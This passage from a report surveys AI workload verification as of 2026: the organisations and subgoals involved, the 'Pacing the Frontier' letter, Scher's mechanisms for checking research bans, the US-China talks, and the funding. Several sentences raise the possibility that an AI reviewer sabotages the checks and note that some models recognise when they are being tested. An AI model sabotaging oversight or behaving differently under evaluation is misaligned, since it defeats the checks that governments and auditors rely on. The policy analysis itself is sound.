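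Another Oxford study, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examines whether a buyer can trust that nobody tampered with a chip in the factory. It finds that no single existing safeguard is enough and recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral bodies could carry out the checks, and manufacturers could share evidence in ways that protect trade secrets. This would help verifiers trust their own equipment. If it led to regular factory inspections, it might also help with 2B, because inspectors could count the chips each factory produces.

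The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works on chips and international policy. Its researchers studied location checks in 2024. These checks partly serve 2B, since they can show that declared chips have moved, but they don't help find chips that nobody registered. Renan Araujo and Onni Aarne of IAPS contributed to the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. IAPS also worked with CNAS on the 2024 proposals for secure, governable chips. It is unknown whether CNAS still has an active verification project.

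The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, has mainly brought researchers together. It initiated the Berkeley workshop that chose a first system to build. James Petrie, the lead author of the FlexHEG design, attended for the institute. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety played a similar role at AViD, where hardware engineers and cryptographers could present their work to people interested in using it.

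The Safe AI Forum, another nonprofit, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for research that would let states verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. The meetings could also help with the shortage of Chinese researchers that participants at the Berkeley workshop noted.

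The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is less certain than MIRI that governments should slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues included verification among seven areas in which the US government should prepare. They intend their measures to be worth taking even if the automation of AI research proves less dangerous than some fear. If it does become dangerous, they would like companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI.

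That would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because the riskiest research and the safety research might use the same models, chips and software. An inspector who knew which programs had run would still have to judge what they were for, which is a problem for subgoal 1B. IFP has also proposed chip mechanisms that report whether a model passed an evaluation, how much compute its training used, or where a chip is, but none of these would identify an experiment's purpose.

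The Existential Risk Observatory is one of the few organisations that have published work mainly on chips that a verifier cannot see, including Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 comparison of proposals. The comparison uses records from Epoch AI, which tracks chip sales and data centres as part of its wider research on AI trends. These records can help a verifier decide where to look, but Epoch does not search for sites that a state has tried to conceal.

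### Auditing a company and checking a rival state

Miles Brundage, the 2020 agenda's lead author, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026. Fortune reported at the time that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. AVERI aims to make outside audits of leading AI companies effective and universal, a goal that expands on the 2020 agenda's first recommendation.

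*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs access to information that the company doesn't publish. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first covers audits of particular systems over a limited period. The fourth would involve continuous checks that should work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

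Suppose an American company claims that it releases no model until the model has passed a test for knowledge of biological weapons. An auditor could read the release records, look for failed tests, interview the engineers and return a month later to check for changes. A court might punish the company for forging records. Chinese inspectors would probably get none of these records, because the US government would treat them as a matter of national security. No court can make both governments cooperate.

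The likely forms of cheating differ too. A company may choose flattering tests or leave out an embarrassing incident, but it would struggle to build a large secret data centre without help from a government. Company audits therefore concentrate on subgoal 1B and can often rely on documents and interviews where a treaty verifier needs taps and sensors. The verifier's incentives also matter, because an auditor that depends on a company for money or access may be too lenient, while a rival state may mistake malfunctions for violations.

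Outside testing already exists on a small scale. The nonprofits METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio evaluate models from leading developers, but external evaluators often have limited resources and see little of how a company develops its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them more access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, check whether the company follows its stated practices in training and deployment, and report incidents. In December, Zvi's *AI #197* mentioned that OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators.

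Embedded evaluators need much less special hardware than a treaty verifier, because the company lets them look at its systems directly. But they still rely on those systems to give accurate information. A foreign government would also have to trust the evaluators, whom it might suspect of working for the company or the company's home state. Taps and independent reruns could give both the evaluators and the foreign government stronger evidence, so some equipment developed for treaties may be used first in audits.

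### University laboratories

Roy Rinberg at Harvard works on recomputation, which serves 1A. At AViD, he presented a prototype that deals with the small, unpredictable differences between runs of the same model. The prototype follows his work with Karvonen and colleagues on limiting how much information someone could hide in a model's answers.

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign also contributes to 1A, through zero-knowledge proofs. Bing-Jyue Chen, from Daniel Kang's lab, described how the field had narrowed the gap between running a model and proving that it ran. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proofs that keep pace with the largest models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. But in the comparison that Xia and colleagues published later in 2026, proving inference on a much smaller model still took hundreds of times as long as running it, so this forecast depends on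 much more progress.

Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proving how much computing a training run used. If such proofs became practical, a state could show, without revealing the model, that a declared run stayed below an agreed limit.

Adam Chlipala of MIT works on formal verification. If mathematical proofs were easier to produce, they could be used to remove flaws from the devices that record traffic or protect secrets. This would support several subgoals, but only if the specification is right. A device can follow its specification and still leak a secret through a channel the designers did not consider.

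Shahin Tajik's group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, in Massachusetts, studies how to detect tampering with AI hardware from its physical properties. Researchers at the institute also developed the timed memory test for the H100. Tamper detection helps protect equipment for every subgoal that concerns known clusters, and the memory test serves subgoal 2A.

### Anthropic's plan for signed answers

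Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that someone could trace them to a particular set of weights. The status of the prototype is unknown.

An outside evaluator could test a model and record a cryptographic commitment to its weights. A customer who later receives a signed answer could check the signature against that commitment to confirm that the same weights produced the answer. If someone had retrained the model since the evaluation, even slightly, the commitment would no longer match, and the evaluation might not apply.

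How much this proves depends on who can create signatures. If an ordinary server at Anthropic held the key, the company or a dishonest employee could sign an answer from another model. A key in the protected part of a chip would be harder to misuse, but the customer would have to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust but take much more computation. Anthropic's commitment allows different methods.

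Anthropic has its own reasons to want such a system, which could reveal that an insider had replaced or altered a deployed model. The system would contribute to subgoal 1A. A valid signature would not show that Anthropic was allowed to use the model for that task, or that its other chips were idle.

### Government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, mainly tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its clearest contribution to verification, the confidential exchange with OpenMined and Anthropic, serves 1B. The institute would be an obvious candidate to run such tests under an agreement. It already works with developers, but that cooperation is voluntary and differs from inspecting a foreign state's data centres.

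ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research, commissioned the three FlexHEG reports of 2025. They cover the equipment, its international uses and the options for building it, so ARIA has supported work on claims under 1A and 1B. It is unknown whether ARIA later funded a working device.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models and works with companies on standards. This work could help a verifier decide what a compliant model must do. It is unknown whether CAISI is developing methods to check what another state's clusters are running.

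Staff at the European institute that hosts Lucid's testbed attack the equipment instead of writing the rules. Governments may also have classified projects. Work on finding undeclared data centres would naturally fall to intelligence agencies, which would have good reason not to publish their methods.

### Which subgoals have teams

In the table, the start date is when the organisation's relevant work began or first became public, unless the entry gives a founding date.

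| Organisation | Legal form and start | Known size and funders | Main output or plan | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo | Company; start unknown | Unknown | Pilot of taps and reruns; memory-wipe tests | 1A, 2A |
| Lucid Computing | Start-up; start unknown | Unknown | Testbed with a red team; test cage | 1A, 2A; some location work for 2B |
| TamperSec | For-profit company; 2024 | Size unknown; four supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Two early enclosures | Supports 1A and 2A |
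| OpenMined | Nonprofit; founded 2017 | Unknown | Demonstration of confidential testing | 1B |
| EQTYLab | Company; start unknown | Unknown | Certificates of data, code and location | 1A |
| RAND | Nonprofit; 2024 | Team size unknown; mainly US government contracts | Four subgoals; prototypes planned | All in its framework, mainly 1A and 2A in engineering |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | Part of a nonprofit; 2024 | Size unknown; donations | Overview of methods; design for known clusters | 1A, 1B, 2A |
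| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | University programme; by 2025 | Unknown | Overview of agreements; traffic recorder design | 1A, 2A; some factory work for 2B |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit; founded 2014 | Team size unknown | Berkeley workshop | Coordination |
| Safe AI Forum | Nonprofit; dialogues since 2023 | Unknown | Meetings of Chinese and Western scientists | Coordination |
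| IAPS | Think tank; by 2024 | Unknown | Study of location checks | 2B in part |
| CNAS | Nonprofit think tank; by 2024 | Team size unknown | Proposals for secure chips | Supports 1A and 2B |
| Institute for Progress | Think tank; start unknown | Team size unknown | Policy proposals | Supports several |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Nonprofit; by 2026 | Unknown | Comparison of ways to find and control chips | 2B |
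| AVERI | Nonprofit; 2026 | Budget for 14 staff sought; $7.5 million raised by launch | Assurance levels for company audits | 1B |
| Harvard group | University; by 2025 | Unknown | Prototype for rerunning answers | 1A |
| Illinois group | University; start unknown | Unknown | Faster zero-knowledge proofs | 1A |
| Birmingham group | University; start unknown | Unknown | Research on proofs of training compute | 1A |
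| MIT group | University; start unknown | Unknown | Formal verification | Supports several |
| Worcester group | University; start unknown | Unknown | Memory test; tamper detection | 2A |
| Anthropic | Company; start unknown | Project size unknown | Prototype of signed outputs promised | 1A |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body; founded 2023 | Team size unknown; UK government | Confidential test with OpenMined | 1B |
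| ARIA | Government agency; by 2025 | Project size unknown; UK government | FlexHEG reports | 1A, 1B |
| CAISI | Government body; start of any verification work unknown | Team size unknown; US government | Model tests and standards | Possibly 1B |

Subgoal 1A has the most teams. Researchers can test a rerun or a signature on a few chips, and companies have customers who want to know which model they are using. Subgoal 2A also has several teams, but their methods are less mature and have mostly been tested on single chips or small machines.

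The organisations working on 1B mainly test models or audit companies. Far fewer have a way to check whether an approved model did forbidden work. That check may require judging thousands of conversations without revealing their contents. Cankaya proposes having AI models make those judgements inside the verification cluster, but this has not yet been convincingly tested.

Almost no public team is dedicated to Subgoal 2B. The Existential Risk Observatory compares policies, Epoch AI collects useful records, and others work on chip locations or factories. None of them is known to be building and testing a complete system for finding a hidden cluster. This may be partly because a company can put a tap on one rack but cannot easily stage a state's attempt to conceal 10,000 chips.

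Counting organisations also makes the field look larger than it is, because some people work across several of them. Cankaya has worked with researchers from MIRI, Oxford and RAND, and Brundage contributed to the RAND and Oxford overviews before founding AVERI. The same few people may carry an assumption from one design to the next. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya argues that the field lacks people and a shared idea of what to build. A common design would make it easier to hire engineers and raise money, but independent attempts to break that design would become more important.

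The shortage of work on 2B would matter from the first day of an agreement. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools for known clusters would let those data centres reopen. While they were closed, a state that wanted to cheat would need a site the inspectors had not found.

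## Demand from companies and governments since July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter to the US government. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that their companies believed they were close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing and testing their own successors. SiliconANGLE quotes their warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

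A copy of the launch list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest and that his company had helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

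The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown, and several had doubts about even having the means. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped the rules around them would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, saw the main value in making people aware that coordination was needed. He preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

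The number of signatures therefore shows broad support for developing the option, but is much weaker evidence of what the signatories would accept in an agreement. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this may reflect the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities.

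### From the size of training runs to the pace of research

Shavit's 2023 scheme was meant to detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and most later designs were also meant to detect large runs. The July letter instead concerns research done by AI systems. A company that uses them this way can make rapid progress through inference and many small experiments, long before it starts a large training run.

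Even if the 10,000 chips in the running example ran only inference, as declared, they could have been running thousands of copies of a model that were inventing better training methods. A verifier who confirmed the declaration would have learned nothing about the pace of research.

Two of the claims that Amodo suggested in response to the letter are closer to what the signatories want. One is that a particular tested model is doing a company's internal research, and the other is that training follows agreed code and data. Checking these claims could stop a developer from using an unapproved model as a researcher or from training with a newly discovered method, but the two sides would first have to agree on which models, code and data are acceptable.

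Governments would also have to agree on how to measure the pace of research. The size of a training run can be measured in computing operations, but research has no equivalent unit. Governments could limit the chip-hours spent on experiments, the capabilities of the models that conduct them, or the improvement from one model to the next. A developer could comply with any one of these limits and still speed up in another way.

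### Checking restrictions on research

Scher had studied a stricter version of this problem in June 2026, a month before the letter. Using MIRI's draft treaty as a framework, he asked how governments could verify a ban on research that advances the most capable AI systems. He deliberately did not specify exactly which research to ban, but his examples are work on general-purpose AI capabilities, possibly the design of better AI chips, and methods that would weaken verification, such as ways to train a model across scattered sites. Some related research could continue under monitoring.

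Scher considered three kinds of violator: a secret state project with excellent security, a known company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue for ideological reasons. His 28 mechanisms cover secret projects, declared organisations, monitored chips, and efforts to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table regroups the main mechanisms by the activity they would check.

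| Activity | How a verifier would check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on new methods | Classify the work on monitored chips by signs such as power draw and memory use | Banned and permitted experiments may look alike |
| Training with a new method | Review the code of training runs on monitored clusters | Secret clusters escape the review |
| Research by AI models | Scan prompts, tool use and outputs, or let chips run only approved models | Users can disguise the work, which needs few chips |
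| Improving training data | Log the data and look, for example, for text that AI generated | Methods of confirming which data trained a model are not ready |
| Chip design | Work with chip factories and the makers of design software | Governments would have to restrict this research too |
| Work at declared organisations | Station auditors there, register research plans and have AI review the code | It is hard to predict what research will lead to |
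| Secret projects | Use whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, search warrants and sting operations | AI research leaves little physical evidence |

Scher considers the review of training code especially valuable because it makes use of a weakness in secret research. Suppose a group discovers a better training method on a small hidden cluster:

1. The group needs far more computing power to turn the discovery into an advanced model.
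2. Most large clusters are under monitoring, so it submits a training job to one of them.
3. Reviewers, or software working for them, compare the job's code with methods already known when the ban began.
4. They find an unfamiliar method, block the run and investigate where it came from.

The review keeps the discovery from being used on the monitored clusters, which under most plausible agreements would include all the largest data centres. It cannot stop the group from making the discovery or from using it on a large cluster that nobody has found.

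At a declared company, an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. This would protect trade secrets better than letting inspectors read everything. However, the inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that the AI reviewer could resist deception and was not trying to sabotage the checks. Scher also suggests permanent human auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

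Verifiers could also test a company's models for gains in ability that its permitted work does not explain. Such a gain would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a training run will make a model. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable.

### Why counting compute is easier

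Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two advanced language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations each, which is one ten-thousandth of the training run in Shavit's example. Eight chips is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

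Even a verifier with access to the site could miss work this small. In the earlier compute accounting example, 500 chips' worth of work was unexplained. That may be too little for a dangerous training run, but it is enough for 62 eight-chip experiments at once.

The main counterargument is that the results of small experiments are often misleading. Industry researchers report that many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one, and some of the most important improvements give different benefits at different scales. A secret project trying to reach the frontier would therefore eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. Researchers still disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research.

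Researchers are also easier to count than ideas. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of them matter at the frontier. He guesses that making their work illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. If it is right, a ban could slow research considerably even though verifiers would miss many violations.

Automation weakens this advantage. A secret project that replaces 200 researchers with copies of a model has far fewer people who might report it, and the copies can work wherever there are chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge, especially if models become good at AI research before an agreement starts. He would try to prevent that, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring models to score low on tests of research ability.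 However, governments could monitor models doing research much more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal and moral objections.

Many of the checks would be intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, and lie detectors, which Scher acknowledges are not reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Compute accounting carries less of this risk because it mostly monitors machines.

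### The Institute for Progress on preparing without slowing down

In August, Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress replied to the July letter with a more cautious plan. They found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were less sure how much it would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. They would first define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage a company to shift resources to safer work only if the company crossed a threshold.

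They recommend that the United States speed up developing verification technologies that would allow agreements between parties who distrust each other, alongside diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations.

Fist and colleagues set five criteria for any measure. It should:

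- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator whose powers others could easily misuse.

Research on verification meets the third and fourth criteria well. It costs little compared with a data centre, and it would let a cautious country see whether its rivals were being equally careful. The fifth criterion is harder to meet once the equipment is in use, because a system that can detect forbidden research can also monitor permitted research.

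Their transparency proposals would give verifiers some of the declarations they need. They want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, which is also the weakness of today's reports of training compute.

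### The case for a British programme

Thomas Milton argued in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that the British government should take the lead. Milton runs Amodo, which could benefit from the programme he proposes, and he discloses this interest.

He estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification, in fewer than a dozen projects. Total spending on technical research aimed at international coordination has been less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million. A £10 million project would therefore put Britain in the lead. These are Amodo's own estimates and depend on what counts as verification, but they are consistent with the same few people appearing in several projects.

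Milton's central proposal is a verification team within the UK AI Security Institute. It would develop in stages:

1. The institute reviews existing pilots, starting with those such as Amodo's in Sheffield. It could also test whether its own experts can disguise training as inference.
2. It asks AI developers which claims they most want to be able to prove.
3. It gives early grants to companies, nonprofits and universities, perhaps together with ARIA or private donors.
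4. It sets up its own team, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.
5. It hosts experiments in which governments and companies jointly try to defeat the methods.

The first stage would need no outside funding and would give the field an assessment it lacks, from experts with access to a state's knowledge of cyberattacks. Tests could take place in British data centres. Milton points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. He would like international experiments on AI verification in 2027 and a prominent place for the subject at that year's AI summit in Geneva.

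His economic argument is weaker. He suggests that every AI data centre might eventually contain verification equipment, which would make its suppliers very valuable. That depends on governments or customers requiring the equipment, and foreign governments might not want British devices in their data centres any more than American ones. Britain's stronger claim is that leading AI developers already trust its institute, although this closeness might make a Chinese verifier suspicious.

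### Research that China and the West could share

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* gives some idea of what Chinese and Western researchers can agree on. It came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government research academy. The contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers or governments to anything.

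Singapore AISI's document discusses how to check compliance with agreements, though not in its "verification" section, which covers ordinary engineering tests. It describes hardware-enabled mechanisms as tools that could show regulators or treaty partners who is running what, where and how much. It calls these mechanisms an area of mutual interest, meaning that rivals can work on them together without giving up much competitive advantage, and lists them among the priorities that recur in every policy area. Another priority is to develop ways to measure how far companies have automated AI research, which any agreement on the pace of AI development would need.

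The consensus is less useful as a guide to building the mechanisms. Its description begins with "given trusted hardware", but the two countries have no such hardware. Most of the research on chips and taps since 2024 has been an attempt to create it or do without it. The main engineering problems the consensus identifies are making the tools efficient and fitting them into existing data centres.

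The Safe AI Forum published the newest agenda, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. The paper, by twelve Chinese and Western co-authors, draws on past cooperation between the United States and China, discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and describes three approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

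These approaches correspond roughly to three reasons for believing a claim. With oversight, the verifier relies on people with access, such as auditors or inspectors. With proof, it relies on evidence it can test itself, such as a cryptographic proof. With infrastructure, it relies on chips, network equipment and buildings that can record or limit what happens inside them. The approaches overlap, since rerunning declared work requires both evidence to test and equipment that recorded the original.

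An operator might claim that only an approved model is doing AI research in a certain data centre. Resident auditors could check which model the staff use and ask them about their work, but might miss a job that runs at night. A zero-knowledge proof could tie selected outputs to the approved weights, but would not cover other outputs. Network taps could record all the traffic, so that the operator could not later leave out another model's outputs, but the recordings would not show what the traffic means. Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary, and in this example each one covers a gap in another.

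They also consider how the two countries could develop verification mechanisms that both trust. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding ones that both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. Their terms for joint research are close to Milton's but put more weight on the two governments' consent.

In joint research, a team that learns how to break a tap also learns how to cheat, so each government will be tempted to keep its best attacks secret. One solution is to test jointly on a data centre that does no sensitive work, publish the flaws the teams find, and let each country run further tests in private. A government could use its private tests to judge whether to trust the device, even if it never revealed the results.

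The paper also has a few Chinese co-authors, which is a small start on addressing the field's shortage of Chinese researchers. Their participation does not show that the Chinese government would accept inspections, but China is more likely to accept a design that Chinese researchers helped to shape than one developed entirely in California.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI again. Their only earlier round of official talks, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. On 24 September 2026, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

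Days later, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

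In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would continue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. It is unknown whether verification came up at the Shenzhen talks.

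An incident channel works only if the country that has the incident chooses to report it, so it is not a form of verification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He also expects the channel to need technical staff. A treaty would need similar reporting duties, definitions and staff, so the channel could help prepare for one. Shared testing practices could also help, because a rule that only approved models may do research requires a test that both countries accept.

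Public money for verification has been modest. The clearest examples are the FlexHEG reports that ARIA commissioned and the government-funded red team at Lucid Computing's European testbed. It is unclear how much of RAND's income from US government contracts goes to this work. Milton's proposed £10 million would be a large addition.

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down. According to VOA, he has also made clear that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The company employees who signed the July letter have therefore asked for tools to do something the president currently opposes.

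### Whether verification makes agreement possible

Most of the field's agendas depend on an argument about what prevents an agreement. It has four premises:

1. Some risks from AI call for limits that no country will accept alone.
2. Governments would accept such limits if they were confident that their rivals were observing them too.
3. Rivals do not trust each other's word, so this confidence has to come from checking.
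4. Checking can be reliable enough without costing too much or exposing too many secrets.

If all four are true, better verification makes possible an agreement that would otherwise fail. Baker and colleagues are cautious about the first steps, writing that the risks may require cooperation, which may require verification. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay about Cankaya's design, argues more confidently that even enemies who don't trust each other at all can make enforceable deals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

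Statements from industry support the second premise. Milton quotes Amodei, who said he would like more time, but that a slowdown was not achievable because rival countries were building the same technology and an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a somewhat slower pace would be good but would need coordination. But company leaders have a reason to blame their rivals, and would not themselves sign a treaty.

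Critics of the second premise argue that states lack the will to restrain themselves, whatever tools they have. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, each country will make the most important decisions internally, based on national and political self-interest. McGuire notes that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to keep going.

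A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a government gives a value of R to a world in which both sides hold back, U to an unrestrained race, and zero to holding back while its rival cheats. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability p, it gains from an agreement only when

p × R > U.

With invented values of R = 3 and U = 2, the government should sign if p is above two-thirds. Verification could change its decision by raising p from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the government expects to win the race and sets U at 3.5, no amount of verification would make signing worthwhile, because even certain compliance is worth only 3. Extending America's lead might therefore make an agreement less attractive to the United States, even as it gives American negotiators more leverage.

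Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that AI companies often cite China as the reason they must race, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. The US government could limit a race among American companies by law, without access to Chinese data centres. Milton concedes in a footnote that if the United States, or even one American developer, slowed down alone, the pace of AI could fall considerably. The government has not imposed such a limit, which suggests that a lack of verification is not the only obstacle, though fear of China may be part of the reason.

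Some who favour talks with China also want to keep arms control out of them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated deal and no bargaining over export controls. This plan needs little verification because neither side would promise to give anything up.

Supporters of verification can answer that better ways to verify agreements make governments more willing to enter them. Harack and colleagues accept that political barriers will rule out some agreements, particularly on weapons, but argue that early research can improve the prospects for others by reducing their cost and the danger to secrets. In the calculation, cheaper and less intrusive checks raise R as well as p. Governments may also come to value a race less. In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing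 Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy sees signs that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. But the evidence is scattered, and it is much easier for governments to agree that a risk exists than to accept inspectors.

Timing strengthens this reply, because a serious accident could change a government's mind within days, while taps, secure chips and trusted clusters take years to develop. If nobody has built them by then, governments that suddenly want an agreement may have to choose between trusting a rival and shutting down data centres. This argument holds even if there is no will to make an agreement today. Sawyer signed the July letter for a similar reason, despite his doubts.

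The argument is therefore a stronger reason to develop the tools than to expect a treaty. A joint experiment would help reveal the political will of the American and Chinese governments without committing either to any limit on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union ran one on nuclear tests in 1988, while they were still rivals. If Washington and Beijing refused even that, better equipment would be unlikely to change their minds soon.

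## How the agendas guide funders and newcomers

With little public money available, AI verification has relied heavily on a few private donors, and one round of grants can make a large difference. A 2024 round came to $4.1 million (roughly £3 million), according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). If Milton is right that the field has spent between £5 million and £15 million in total, that round supplied between a fifth and three-fifths of the money.

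### Grants for prototypes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round was for FlexHEG, a design that pairs an AI chip with a second processor that attests to the chip's work. The fund's *Application Announcement* offered money for prototypes and paper designs, attempts to break the components, and projects that challenged the assumptions behind FlexHEG. The fund urged applicants to first read a memo from that August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which summarised the idea.

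The fund wanted quick results and was willing to pay extra for them. Engineers rate the maturity of a technology on a nine-point scale, and the fund hoped to move components from levels 2–4 (roughly, a concept or a laboratory test) to levels 6–7 (a prototype that works in realistic conditions) within 12 months. Recipients normally had to publish their designs as open source, with exceptions for parts such as tamper detectors, which might work less well if attackers could study them.

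The investor Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recommended sum, $1.34 million, was for two projects at the company Earendil. Amodo was to receive $1.23 million, the University of Southern California $512,000 and TamperSec $461,000. Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst were to share $233,000. The fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons.

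The next large offer was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* in 2025. Longview, which advises donors, wanted prototypes that could be in use within one to five years, so it preferred firmware updates and add-on devices to new chips. Its examples included a system to locate chips to within about 100 to 500 kilometres, offline licences, bandwidth limits, power sensors and enclosures for Nvidia chips. It also offered to pay dedicated teams or contest entrants to attack these devices.

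Longview Philanthropy aimed these devices at states that would cheat only if they expected to escape detection. It thought verifiers could check ordinary companies without special hardware, and that no hardware would stop a state that was willing to cheat openly. It is unknown which projects won money. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but their work included advocacy and communications, and Longview offers its report on the grants only to people considering donating more than $100,000.

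### Support for people and new organisations

In 2026 funders put more effort into finding people. The AViD organisers offered research grants with quick decisions, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, though the sums and winners are unknown. The same summary pointed readers to the *Navigators Incubator* at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The incubator roughly matches participants' salaries, up to a cap, while they study a problem and plan an organisation to solve it. "Secure compute verification" is one of six problems for the first cohort. Coefficient hopes for projects that could grow to $10 million or more, but a place does not guarantee further funding.

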